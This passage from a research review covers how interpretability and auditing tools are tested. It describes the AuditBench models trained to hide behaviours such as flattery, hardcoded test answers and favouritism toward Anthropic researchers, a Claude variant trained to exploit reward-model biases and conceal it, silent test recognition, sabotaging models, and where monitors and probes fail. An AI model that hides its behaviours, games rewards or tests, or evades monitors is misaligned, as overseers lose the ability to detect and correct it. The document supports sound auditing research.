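The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, in which it tries several descriptions and becomes more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions. The researchers score the reconstructions with $R^2$, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructor recovers.

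The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in early runs some turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced it only slightly, so the verbaliser was probably not encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

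The descriptions often contained false claims about the text, and further training did not reduce the rate. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser's description included the name of a source that was not in the passage. Claims were more reliable when they concerned a general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once.

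A description with some false details can still suggest what to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle. They also argue that an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's answer to a leading question, because the oracle could guess from the question.

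They used the same tool to look for cases where Claude recognised a test without saying so. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any description said it was in a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts, so small differences between these percentages are weak evidence of awareness. Experiments that changed the model or the test provide better evidence. Steering Claude towards believing it was in a test raised the measure, steering it away lowered it, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it too. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect this awareness.

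The autoencoder also provided a starting point for activation oracles. Oracles built from it did better than oracles with no earlier training on activations, but a model trained only to predict the preceding tokens was often as good and took less compute to train. Rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by about 10%.

The most demanding test was a full audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had used a made-up research paper to teach it that the system scoring its answers in training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They had then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. LLM agents with different tools had to find out why it behaved this way. Agents with the autoencoder could do this without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents could search the part of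 the training data that contained the made-up paper, searching worked well on its own and the autoencoder added nothing.

The grading may have favoured the autoencoder, because the researchers had extended an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They had also built the autoencoder from the model organism, so the verbaliser already contained information about the made-up paper. It could have mentioned the biases without reading them from the activations, just as the oracle discussed censored subjects without any activations. Fornasiere and colleagues found that oracles built from a model with a hidden behaviour failed to detect it. The autoencoder did not have this problem, although the models and training methods were too different for a direct comparison. The results also depended on the layer, as autoencoders trained on a later one often mentioned individual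 biases but not the idea that connected them.

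## Whether better tools help the person or agent who needs the answer

An auditor with a good tool still has to decide when to use it, pick out the useful part of its output, and work out what that part means. Most tests of interpretability methods score only the output. An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues covered these steps too, because it scored the agents' conclusions, but it tested only one model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. To compare tools, researchers need many models with known hidden behaviours, and an auditor who can investigate each one repeatedly without remembering the answer.

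### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to make 56 such models. Each responds as a fictional assistant named PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary replies. Others appear only in certain contexts. The "contextual optimism" model, for example, gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else.

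Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the researchers used two ways of teaching it and two ways of teaching the model to hide it. They taught it with either

- 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour (transcript distillation), or
- 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour (synthetic document fine-tuning).

Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on 9%. To train the models to conceal the behaviour, the researchers collected such admissions and had a language model rewrite the replies without them. Supervised fine-tuning used only the rewritten replies, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original admissions as examples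 of what to avoid. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1% respectively.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and give it instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed 10 guesses, and an LLM judge counted the run as a success if any of them described the true behaviour. This is a generous criterion, since a successful agent could still give a developer nine wrong guesses along with the right one. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

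| Tool | What it let the agent do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Send messages and set instructions | About 37% success |
| Prefilling | Choose the opening words of the model's reply | No better than chat |
| User sampling | Make the model write the user's message | Modest gains |
| Text completion | Make the model continue plain text outside a chat | Agents often left it unused |
| Petri | Read 50 conversations that another auditing agent had held with the model | Similar to chat overall, but found different behaviours |
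| Scaffolded prefilling | Have a helper model write up to 100 varied inputs for prefilling | Substantially better than chat |
| Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion | Have the helper do the same for these tools | Above 50%, the best results |
| Activation oracle | Read descriptions of activations from 50 fixed prompts | Beat chat on 8 of 14 behaviours in the easiest group of models |
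| Steering towards admissions | Compare normal and steered replies | Beat chat on 6 behaviours |
| Steering towards honesty | Compare normal and steered replies | Mixed |
| SAE and logit lens | Read features or predicted words from 50 fixed prompts | Mixed |

The percentages in the table come from the first edition of the benchmark, which had a fault in the KTO training data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models learned to finish a reply and then write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found such messages in 20.3% of the transcripts they checked, nearly all from KTO models. This could have distorted the comparison between tools, because even without a tool, a model with the fault produces the kind of text that user sampling is meant to obtain. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the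 models and reran every experiment, and the scaffolded tools again did best overall.

Success depended heavily on how a model had been trained. In the revised edition, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, but only 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On this harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Each tool had 224 runs on these models, so the difference between two tools has a standard error of up to about 4 points, and there is no good evidence that any tool helped.

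A company that tested its tools only on models trained on documents could become much too confident in them. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of training best resembles how a real model might acquire a hidden behaviour. All 56 models could be too easy a test, since fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour tends to change a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be more diffuse.

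### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, they gave all of a tool's output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for 10 guesses. In another, they told an LLM judge the true behaviour and asked whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's results, a pattern the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

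The clearest case is a model that hardcodes test cases, writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The SAE gave the agents a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check whether the model was writing code to fit the tests.

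The SAE was much more useful for a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. On the version trained on documents and then given supervised fine-tuning, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with the SAE. The SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The difference may be partly because the bias comes out when someone raises the topic, whereas hardcoding shows only in a particular kind of request within a very broad topic.

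The agent found the same bias more often with other general tools, succeeding in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The results for the SAE and the oracle may be somewhat inflated, because this was one of 12 models that the researchers had used to develop the tools. The contextual optimism models were not among the 12, and none of the white-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped with them. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. This worked because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

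A tool's contribution to the agent's success depends on three things:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{use}) \times P(\text{clue} \mid \text{use}) \times P(\text{right guess} \mid \text{clue})$$

A tool helps an agent only if the agent uses it, the tool gives a clue, and the agent interprets the clue correctly. Testing the tool's output measures only the second of these. If a tool gives a clue 90% of the time, but the agent uses it in a third of its runs and interprets the clue correctly half the time, the agent succeeds in 15% of runs. In AuditBench, agents never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with the plain version of the tool succeeded in about 15% of runs on document-trained models whose behaviours the scaffolded version reliably brought out.

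Scaffolding mainly raises the first term, because the agent no longer has to think of good inputs or keep calling the tool. Agents that chose their own prefills often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those with the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering with the honesty vector made models admit to faults they did not have. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11. The standard error is up to about 5 points, so Petri's effect could be due to chance, but honesty steering probably did harm.

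Part of the gap comes from hindsight. A judge who already knows that a model hardcodes test cases will see why a feature for input and output formats matters. The agent, which doesn't know this, sees the feature in a long list and has no reason to single it out. A high score from such a judge shows that the clue is present, but not that someone without the answer would notice it.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a regular review of research papers, concludes from the first edition that the agent is the bottleneck and notes that Haiku 4.5 is quite weak. A stronger agent might get more out of the SAE, but it might also find more behaviours by chatting, leaving less for the tools to add. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

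### General and specialised tools in the audit

General tools produced the largest gains. Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion need no labelled examples of the hidden behaviour, and the agent can direct them with a hint in words. Steering vectors, the most specialised tools, did less well than the best general tools. The researchers computed each vector from a few pairs of prompts to push the model towards honesty or admissions.

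AuditBench included no probes for the 14 behaviours because the agent was not supposed to know what to look for. Its results therefore apply to the search for unknown problems, and do not show how well a probe would work once an auditor suspected a particular bias.

The benchmark may also underrate the activation oracle, which answered the same question about every token in 50 fixed prompts. The agent only read these answers. If it could have asked its own questions, it might have followed up on a hint about regulation, but it might also have asked leading questions and received invented answers.

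The white-box tools needed more preparation than one might expect of general-purpose methods. Their raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers added filters and tuned them on the 12 development models. For example, they had a language model discard SAE features that described only grammar or formatting, then score how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme. They needed models with known hidden behaviour to choose the cut-off for this score. A team using the same SAE on a very different model may have to repeat some of this work.

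### From agents to people

AuditBench uses an agent in place of a human auditor. Human auditors are scarce, and once a team has learned a model's secret, it cannot audit that model again. But an agent might rank the tools differently from a person. A person might immediately see why the programming feature matters, or give up on a list that an agent would read to the end.

It is easier to test a tool without its user. Chen and colleagues proposed a simulation evaluation, which checks whether an explanation points to the right answer before anyone sees it. AuditBench's tests of tools without the agent are very similar, and the tool-to-agent gap shows that such tests can overestimate how much a tool helps. They are better for ruling tools out, because a user cannot find a clue that the output does not contain.

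Evidence from human auditors is limited. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a study by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. With so few teams, it is hard to separate the tools' effect from the auditors' skill. They also cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

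In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. This is a good result for a realistic procedure, although the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. The test measured the person and the agent together, so it does not show how much the agent helped the person.

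To measure whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare their performance on the same task. Asking people which explanation they like is easier, but doesn't show whether it helps them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey of people's preferences. A neural network had identified animals in photographs, and 148 people saw up to six explanations for each photograph, each of which highlighted regions of the image. They could choose up to two explanations as the best.

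ProtoPNet, a method that compares parts of an image with learned examples, scored highest with 1,045 points. ACE, which looks for concepts such as body parts, scored 763, and RISE, which tests the effect of hiding random parts of the image, scored 643. People with experience of explanation methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those without such experience preferred ACE.

The respondents had also listed the features they thought most important for recognising each animal, and their preferences sometimes matched these lists. For example, ACE's score for elephants correlated with whether people expected the trunk to matter. If the network had recognised elephants by the grass around them, people might still have liked an explanation that highlighted the trunk, but it would have misled them about the network. The survey did not measure whether anyone could predict or correct the network's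 mistakes.

Presentation can affect such results too. In a pilot study, the methods' different graphical styles confused people and made the methods hard to compare, so the survey's designer, Zofia Frąckowiak, redrew all the explanations in one style. This made the comparison fairer, but someone who downloads one of the methods will see its explanations in their original style.

### What different users need

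Even a well-designed study with one group of users may say little about another. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, surveyed interpretability methods for language models according to who would use them:

- A developer fixing an unusual error needs an explanation of that one case. A developer who wants to improve or edit the model may need to know what its internal components do in general.
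- A physician needs to know why the model made its prediction for a particular patient. A general account of how the model treats all patients is less useful when deciding what to do next.
- A scientist usually wants the general pattern. In one study they cite, researchers interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts.
- A regulator may only need to know whether the model performs equally well for two groups of people. A test set that works on any model can answer this without explaining a single decision.

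The regulator in this list has a known question, while an auditor like the one in AuditBench needs tools that suggest hypotheses.

Calderon and Reichart also compared the interpretability methods used in language technology research with those used in other fields. They retrieved over 14,000 papers and had a language model select about 2,000 relevant ones. Researchers in other fields rarely used explanations of a model's internal components. They often used SHAP and LIME, and nearly half of their papers used explanations written in ordinary language.

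These figures do not necessarily show what people need. Calderon and Reichart think SHAP and LIME are popular partly because their software is easy to use. A survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, supports this. When asked how they chose a method, 53% mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% mentioned popularity, and 29% mentioned rigorous research.

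In the same survey, 26 of the 34 said explanations had been at least moderately helpful. But 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and only four had run a user study. People who like explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

### How often researchers test usefulness

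Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. Only 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve.

The small percentages are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If the model were wrong 12% of the time on every question, whether the right answer was yes or no, it would label about 12% of papers as having user studies even if none did. It is probably more reliable than that on such a simple question, but the figure shows only that user studies are rare. The sample also leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

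In one review that Stefanowski cites, 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, but most did not test this with users. In another, only 5% of 381 papers explicitly focused on evaluating explanation methods in depth.

Some uses of an explanation do not require a user study. Stefanowski describes a network that tended to classify people wearing neckties as not smiling. His team used maps of the important pixels to find this bias, then tried several methods of removing the necktie concept from the network, most of which improved measures of fairness. Since the aim was to repair the network, they could measure success on the network itself. They could probably have found the bias without the maps, by comparing error rates for people with and without neckties.

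### Checking a metric against a human task

Running a study with people for every new method would take too long, so Moshkovitz and colleagues propose task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would use an automatic metric only after showing that it predicts how well people perform a particular task.

Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to notice when a model has relied on an irrelevant detail, and a researcher believes that shorter explanations will help. The researcher would give officers explanations of different lengths and count how many faulty decisions they caught. If length predicted the count, it could be used as a quick way to score new methods on this task. A hospital would have to test it again, because its doctors might need details that the loan officers didn't.

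Unlike in the usual practice, researchers treat the value of a short or stable explanation as a hypothesis. Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation already separated formal metrics from tests with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues want results from one level to determine which metrics researchers may use at another.

This validation could take a lot of work. The metric has to predict differences between methods, so a study needs many methods as well as many people. With only six methods, a rank correlation of 0.83 between the metric and human performance would just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance, however many loan officers took part. A metric could also stop predicting human performance once researchers began designing methods to score well on it.

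Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should define what interpretability methods are for before developing them, and that the field has "largely inverted the natural research order." Researchers cannot test whether an explanation is complete until they have said what it should cover, or interpret the result until they know who will use it. A map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram does not help a radiologist who has already seen the lesion and wants to know what to do about it.

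They mean that the later steps depend logically on definitions, not that every project must begin with a definition. A researcher could start from a practical problem and discover that a definition is missing. Ivanova and colleagues did this with their sycophancy labels, which could not separate flattery from uncertainty.

Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that explainability could progress without much theory, as deep learning did for years. They argue that anyone could see whether deep learning's predictions had improved, whereas explainability has no such clear measure of progress, so a new method may add to the confusion. This argument is weaker for tasks in which researchers already know the answer, such as finding a secret word or a hidden behaviour, because they can check whether a method is useful before anyone agrees on what an explanation is.

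Moshkovitz and colleagues do not ask researchers to stop developing methods, and their criticism is not aimed at studies of a model's internals done mainly for scientific understanding. A precisely defined method is not necessarily useful. A counterfactual explanation, for example, is meant to identify the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. It can do this correctly and still be useless to a loan applicant if the change it identifies is being ten years younger.

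## What a benchmark result can justify when choosing a method

A company choosing a tool to monitor its chatbot will probably look at published comparisons. Even if probes beat LLM monitors on most tasks in a benchmark, a probe may be the wrong choice for the company. The company's task may be unlike the ones in the benchmark, and it may not have the labels that the researchers had. The probes' lead could also be due to chance.

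### How researchers choose the tasks

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues explain in the workshop version of their work that language models already do so well on existing tests of chain-of-thought monitoring that there is little room for improvement. They therefore favoured tasks that monitors found hard, but did not rule out tasks that a probe could solve. For their March 2026 post, Ivanova and colleagues also picked hard cases within a task. When a chain of thought contained several points from which Qwen would soon stop, they kept the least obvious one.

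Testing only on tasks that one method fails can reverse a comparison. Suppose a monitor can solve 80 of 100 tasks and a probe can solve 60, and that they succeed independently of each other. If researchers keep only the 20 tasks the monitor fails, the probe will solve about 12 of them and the monitor none. Anyone judging by those 20 tasks would choose the probe, although the monitor is more likely to solve a task drawn at random from the 100.

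The filter was less strict in practice, since monitors still led on some of the nine tasks. It also suits the tasks' purpose of helping researchers develop methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that a task that is easy for monitors can still be a useful test of a new method. For example, a good activation oracle should be able to count how often "strawberry" appears in a chain of thought, even though a monitor can too. A company choosing a tool needs a sample of the tasks it will actually face.

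For AxBench, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from published lists of SAE features to make the comparison fair to SAEs. Every concept therefore came from the description of a feature in the dictionary, whereas an analyst with their own concept might find no matching feature. This selection favoured the SAEs, which makes their poor results more convincing.

The choice also had disadvantages for the SAEs. Wu and colleagues generated their test data from feature descriptions written by language models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. If a description was wrong, they tested the feature on the wrong concept. They also had to test the instruction-tuned version of the smaller Gemma model with SAEs trained on the base model.

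### What each method had to work with

A method's score depends partly on the resources put into it. In the stopping task, the probes learned from 46,160 labelled examples. For each kind of probe, Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, then tried 99 cut-offs for the best one. The monitors had a written instruction and at most a few examples. The researchers tried several prompts, with GPT-5.2 set to medium reasoning, and the later version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, used optimised prompts.

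It is hard to say what equal resources would be. GPT-5.2 needed no labels for the stopping task, but OpenAI had already spent a great deal on training it. A company that can use GPT-5.2 for a small fee can ignore that cost, but one that wants to use an SAE on its own model may have to pay to train the SAE.

Results for different amounts of training data are more useful than a single score. On ten of the AxBench concepts, Wu and colleagues trained their ReFT-r1 method with between 6 and 144 examples per concept. In the earlier layers, scores rose as they added examples, then levelled off. A company with 50 labels could use results like these to estimate how well a specialised method would do. The stopping scores are only for probes with 46,160 examples, so they are little help to a company with 200.

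### How many tasks it takes

In the March post, the best method that did not use an LLM beat the best monitor on six of the nine tasks. A result like this can easily happen by chance. If two methods are equally good, and each is equally likely to win any task, the probability that a particular one wins at least five of seven independent tasks is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{5} + \binom{7}{6} + \binom{7}{7}}{2^7} = \frac{21 + 7 + 1}{128} = \frac{29}{128} \approx 23\%$$

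Suppose two methods are equally likely to win each task, and the results are independent. The probability that one of them wins at least five of seven tasks is then 45%, and the probability that a particular method wins at least six of nine is 25%. If a particular method won all seven, that would be good evidence that it is better on such tasks, since the probability of this happening by chance is under 1%.

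With so few tasks, researchers can also miss real differences. A method that was better on 70% of all possible tasks would be better on all seven only 8% of the time. Researchers would need about 40 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold.

The reasoning tasks are not independent either. Stopping and self-deletion share a design, and so do sycophancy and the professor's hint. If the tasks in each pair always had the same winner, the probability of at least five wins would rise from 23% to 28%.

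Comparing the best method of each type can also favour the type whose scores vary more independently. On most tasks, Ivanova and colleagues compared the best of four non-LLM methods with the best of four monitors. All four monitors used GPT-5.2, so their scores were probably more correlated than the other methods' scores. In the extreme case, where the monitors always have identical scores and the other four methods vary independently, the best of those four would beat the monitors on 80% of tasks even if every method were equally good. It would win at least five of seven tasks 85% of the time. The real effect must be smaller, but a company has to choose one method before it knows which will do best.

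Counting wins ignores how large they are. The probes' lead on the stopping task was far too large to be luck, so a company that wants to predict when Qwen will stop reasoning can rely on that result. The calculations above apply to the broader claim that probes will do better on tasks nobody has tested.

AxBench used 500 concepts per layer, so luck matters much less, but an average can still mislead someone who has only one concept to steer. Difference-in-means steered better than the SAE on average but won on only about 60% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and on 52% in the later layer of the larger model, so that person should try both. Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, so the average there is a good guide to a single concept.

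### When the proxy becomes the target

A benchmark can stop being a good measure once researchers develop methods to do well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which relies on proxy tasks to track progress towards larger goals, gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark made of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

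A simple model shows how the score and the goal can come apart. Let a method's score be

$$P = G + E$$

where $G$ is how much the method helps with the real goal and $E$ is how well it suits the quirks of the proxy task. Suppose $G$ and $E$ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers try a number of methods and keep the one with the highest score.

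| Methods tried | Average score of the winner | Average value for the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The search is still worthwhile, because the winner's real value rises with its score. But half of the winner's score comes from quirks, so the gap between score and real value grows as researchers try more methods. The outcome can be worse if a method improves its score by giving up something useful. For example, a lie detector trained further on open admissions might learn to ignore subtler signs of deception, and its real performance would fall as its score rose.

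The pragmatists' advice to keep checking the proxy against the goal is sensible, but it includes no method for noticing that a proxy has stopped working. Researchers usually cannot compare the two directly, because the goal often concerns future models.

A second proxy task that works differently and is not used during development can partly solve this problem. For the lie detector, the second task could use a model trained to deceive without ever admitting it. If scores on the first task keep rising while scores on the second stay flat, the gains probably come from quirks of the first task. The out-of-distribution tests for the reasoning tasks can serve this purpose, but only as long as developers don't tune their methods on them.

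### Whether measuring success crowds out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh makes a different criticism of proxy tasks. The post describes two scoreboards for interpretability. The understanding scoreboard records whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works, and the intervention scoreboard records whether a method improved a chosen number, such as how often a model deceives people. According to the post, pragmatic researchers try to use both, but the number is easier to see and soon determines which projects continue. These researchers also have to study a model's internals while competing with simpler methods that skip that work.

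Natural language autoencoders are yogesh's main example of a method that could fail on both scoreboards. Nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that produced it, and the description may mention thoughts that the activation does not contain. The developers acknowledge both problems, but the descriptions still gave them useful leads on behaviour such as Claude's unexpected replies in Russian.

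The pragmatists have three main replies:

- A proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers who think they understand something about a model can make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, then test it.
- Practical tests can correct mistaken ideas about models. Google DeepMind's team had expected that classifiers built from a few interpretable SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. Testing showed that this was mostly false.
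- Some researchers should still follow their curiosity, although members of the team disagree about how many. The team thinks that too many already do, because they find this work the most appealing.

The pragmatists would accept a method's success on an important task as evidence of progress if simpler methods had failed at it. For yogesh, that success would count as intervention but not necessarily as understanding. Evidence of understanding would have to reveal real structure inside the model, and it could come from a method that loses to simple baselines. Both sides should be able to accept as evidence a surprising prediction that is based on an account of how the model works and then confirmed by an experiment.

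### Standards for a claim about a model

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability to become a way of evaluating models. A benchmark score cannot distinguish a model that reasons soundly from one that reaches the same answers by a fragile shortcut. To make this distinction, they argue, claims about a model's internals must be:

- falsifiable, so that a targeted test or intervention could prove them wrong;
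- reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism each time, including on unfamiliar inputs;
- predictive, so that they imply what the model will do under conditions nobody has tested.

The main example in Lee and colleagues' paper is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for "doctor", and the model uses the masculine "El doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes this and want to know whether it responds to the doctor's profession, which could be a sign of bias. In an imaginary training set where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron for doctors and a neuron for men would behave identically. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them, because only a neuron for doctors should be active. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim can be falsifiable and reproducible and still not be a sound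 basis for changing the model.

They rate four common approaches:

| Approach | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which have to base their answers on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, which indicates the tokens a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

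SAEs rate poorly because their features depend heavily on the data. In one case that Lee and colleagues cite, a feature for refusing requests, found using chat data, did not carry over to web text. Lee and colleagues based the ratings on judgement, not an experiment, and their "yes" for probing looks generous. They say a finding should hold on unfamiliar data, yet the probes for sycophancy fell to about chance on sarcastic comments.

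Lee and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that a model uses a shortcut just because one is available. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On popular datasets, models could often guess the answer from one statement alone, but later research found that models trained on both did not necessarily rely on this shortcut. Likewise, the sycophancy probes may not have relied on Qwen's uncertainty, even though they could have.

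These standards don't favour general or specialised methods, and a detector can be useful even if nobody can explain how it works. A company can still apply the standards to its own choice by writing down which method it expects to perform better, and by how much, before testing that prediction on its own data.

### A known question with plenty of labels

An imaginary insurer runs a chatbot on its own computers and wants to catch replies that give medical advice. Its staff have labelled 5,000 such replies and 20,000 acceptable ones. Customers ask much the same questions every month, and the insurer does not plan to change the model this year. The chatbot writes 100,000 replies a day, and 1% of them give medical advice.

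The insurer trains a probe on the older replies and tests it on the newest, which include 1,000 with medical advice. The probe catches 90% of these and an LLM monitor catches 92%. Each wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies. The monitor costs $0.002 per reply, while the probe costs almost nothing to run.

The insurer could also let the probe decide the clear cases and send the other 8% to the monitor, as Kramár and colleagues did with Gemini. If this combination is as accurate as the monitor, the daily results are:

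| | Probe | Monitor | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice caught | 900 | 920 | 920 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Running cost | almost $0 | $200 | $16 |

The combination catches 20 more replies than the probe, at $0.80 per extra catch. The insurer should use the combination if a missed reply costs it more than that on average, and the probe alone otherwise. With the monitor alone, each extra catch would cost $10. Each catch rate has a standard error of about one point, so the two-point difference is uncertain, and the insurer should repeat the test as it collects more labels.

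A specialised tool makes sense here because the labels already exist and the replies change little from month to month. If the insurer later replaced the model, it would need a new probe. But unlike the sycophancy labels, the insurer's labels depend only on the text, so it could run the old replies through the new model and train the new probe on the resulting activations.

### An open-ended audit of a new model

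An imaginary safety team has 300 working hours to examine a new model before release. It has no labels and no particular suspicion. The team reads transcripts, questions the model and looks through SAE features, then lists 40 possible problems. Two of them are real, but the team does not know this.

As in the earlier break-even example, a specialised tool takes 11 hours per problem to build and test. For simplicity, this example assumes that specialised tools never make mistakes. A general tool takes one hour per problem, detects 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 20% of suspected problems that aren't real. The team could use general tools to narrow down the list, then build specialised tools for the problems they flag.

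| Plan | Hours needed | Real problems missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools for all 40 problems | 440 | 0 |
| One general tool, then specialised tools for the problems it flags | 141 | 0.40 |
| Two general tools, then specialised tools for the problems that either flags | 252 | 0.08 |

The team doesn't have time for the first plan. Adding a second general tool takes about 110 more hours and prevents 0.32 missed problems on average, or one for every 345 hours. If releasing the model with a hidden problem would do more harm than losing 345 hours of work, the second tool is worth using.

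The figures for two general tools assume that the tools' errors are independent. In AuditBench, nearly every tool failed on the hardest models, so a second tool might help much less. The team would do better to combine tools that work differently, such as an agent that questions the model and an oracle that reads its activations. It should also keep looking for problems to add to the list, since none of the three plans can detect an unlisted problem.

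AuditBench is a better guide to this choice than the nine reasoning tasks, because its agents also began without knowing what to look for. For the insurer, tests on its own labelled replies are more relevant than either benchmark.

| | Insurer | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 25,000 already exist, so a probe is cheap to build. | There are none at first, so the team starts with general tools. |
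| Expected change in the data | Small, so past replies are a good guide. | Unknown, so the team needs to test each finding in new situations. |
| Cost of errors | Above $0.80 per missed reply, the insurer should add the monitor. | Above 345 hours per missed problem, the team should add a second general tool. |
| Number of questions | One, so a single specialised tool is enough. | 40 or more, which is too many to build a specialised tool for each. |

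The choice would change if these facts changed. If the insurer wanted to check for 40 kinds of bad reply and had no labels for them, it should start with a monitor. If the safety team then confirmed a problem, it could use the examples it had found to train a probe to detect that problem after release.
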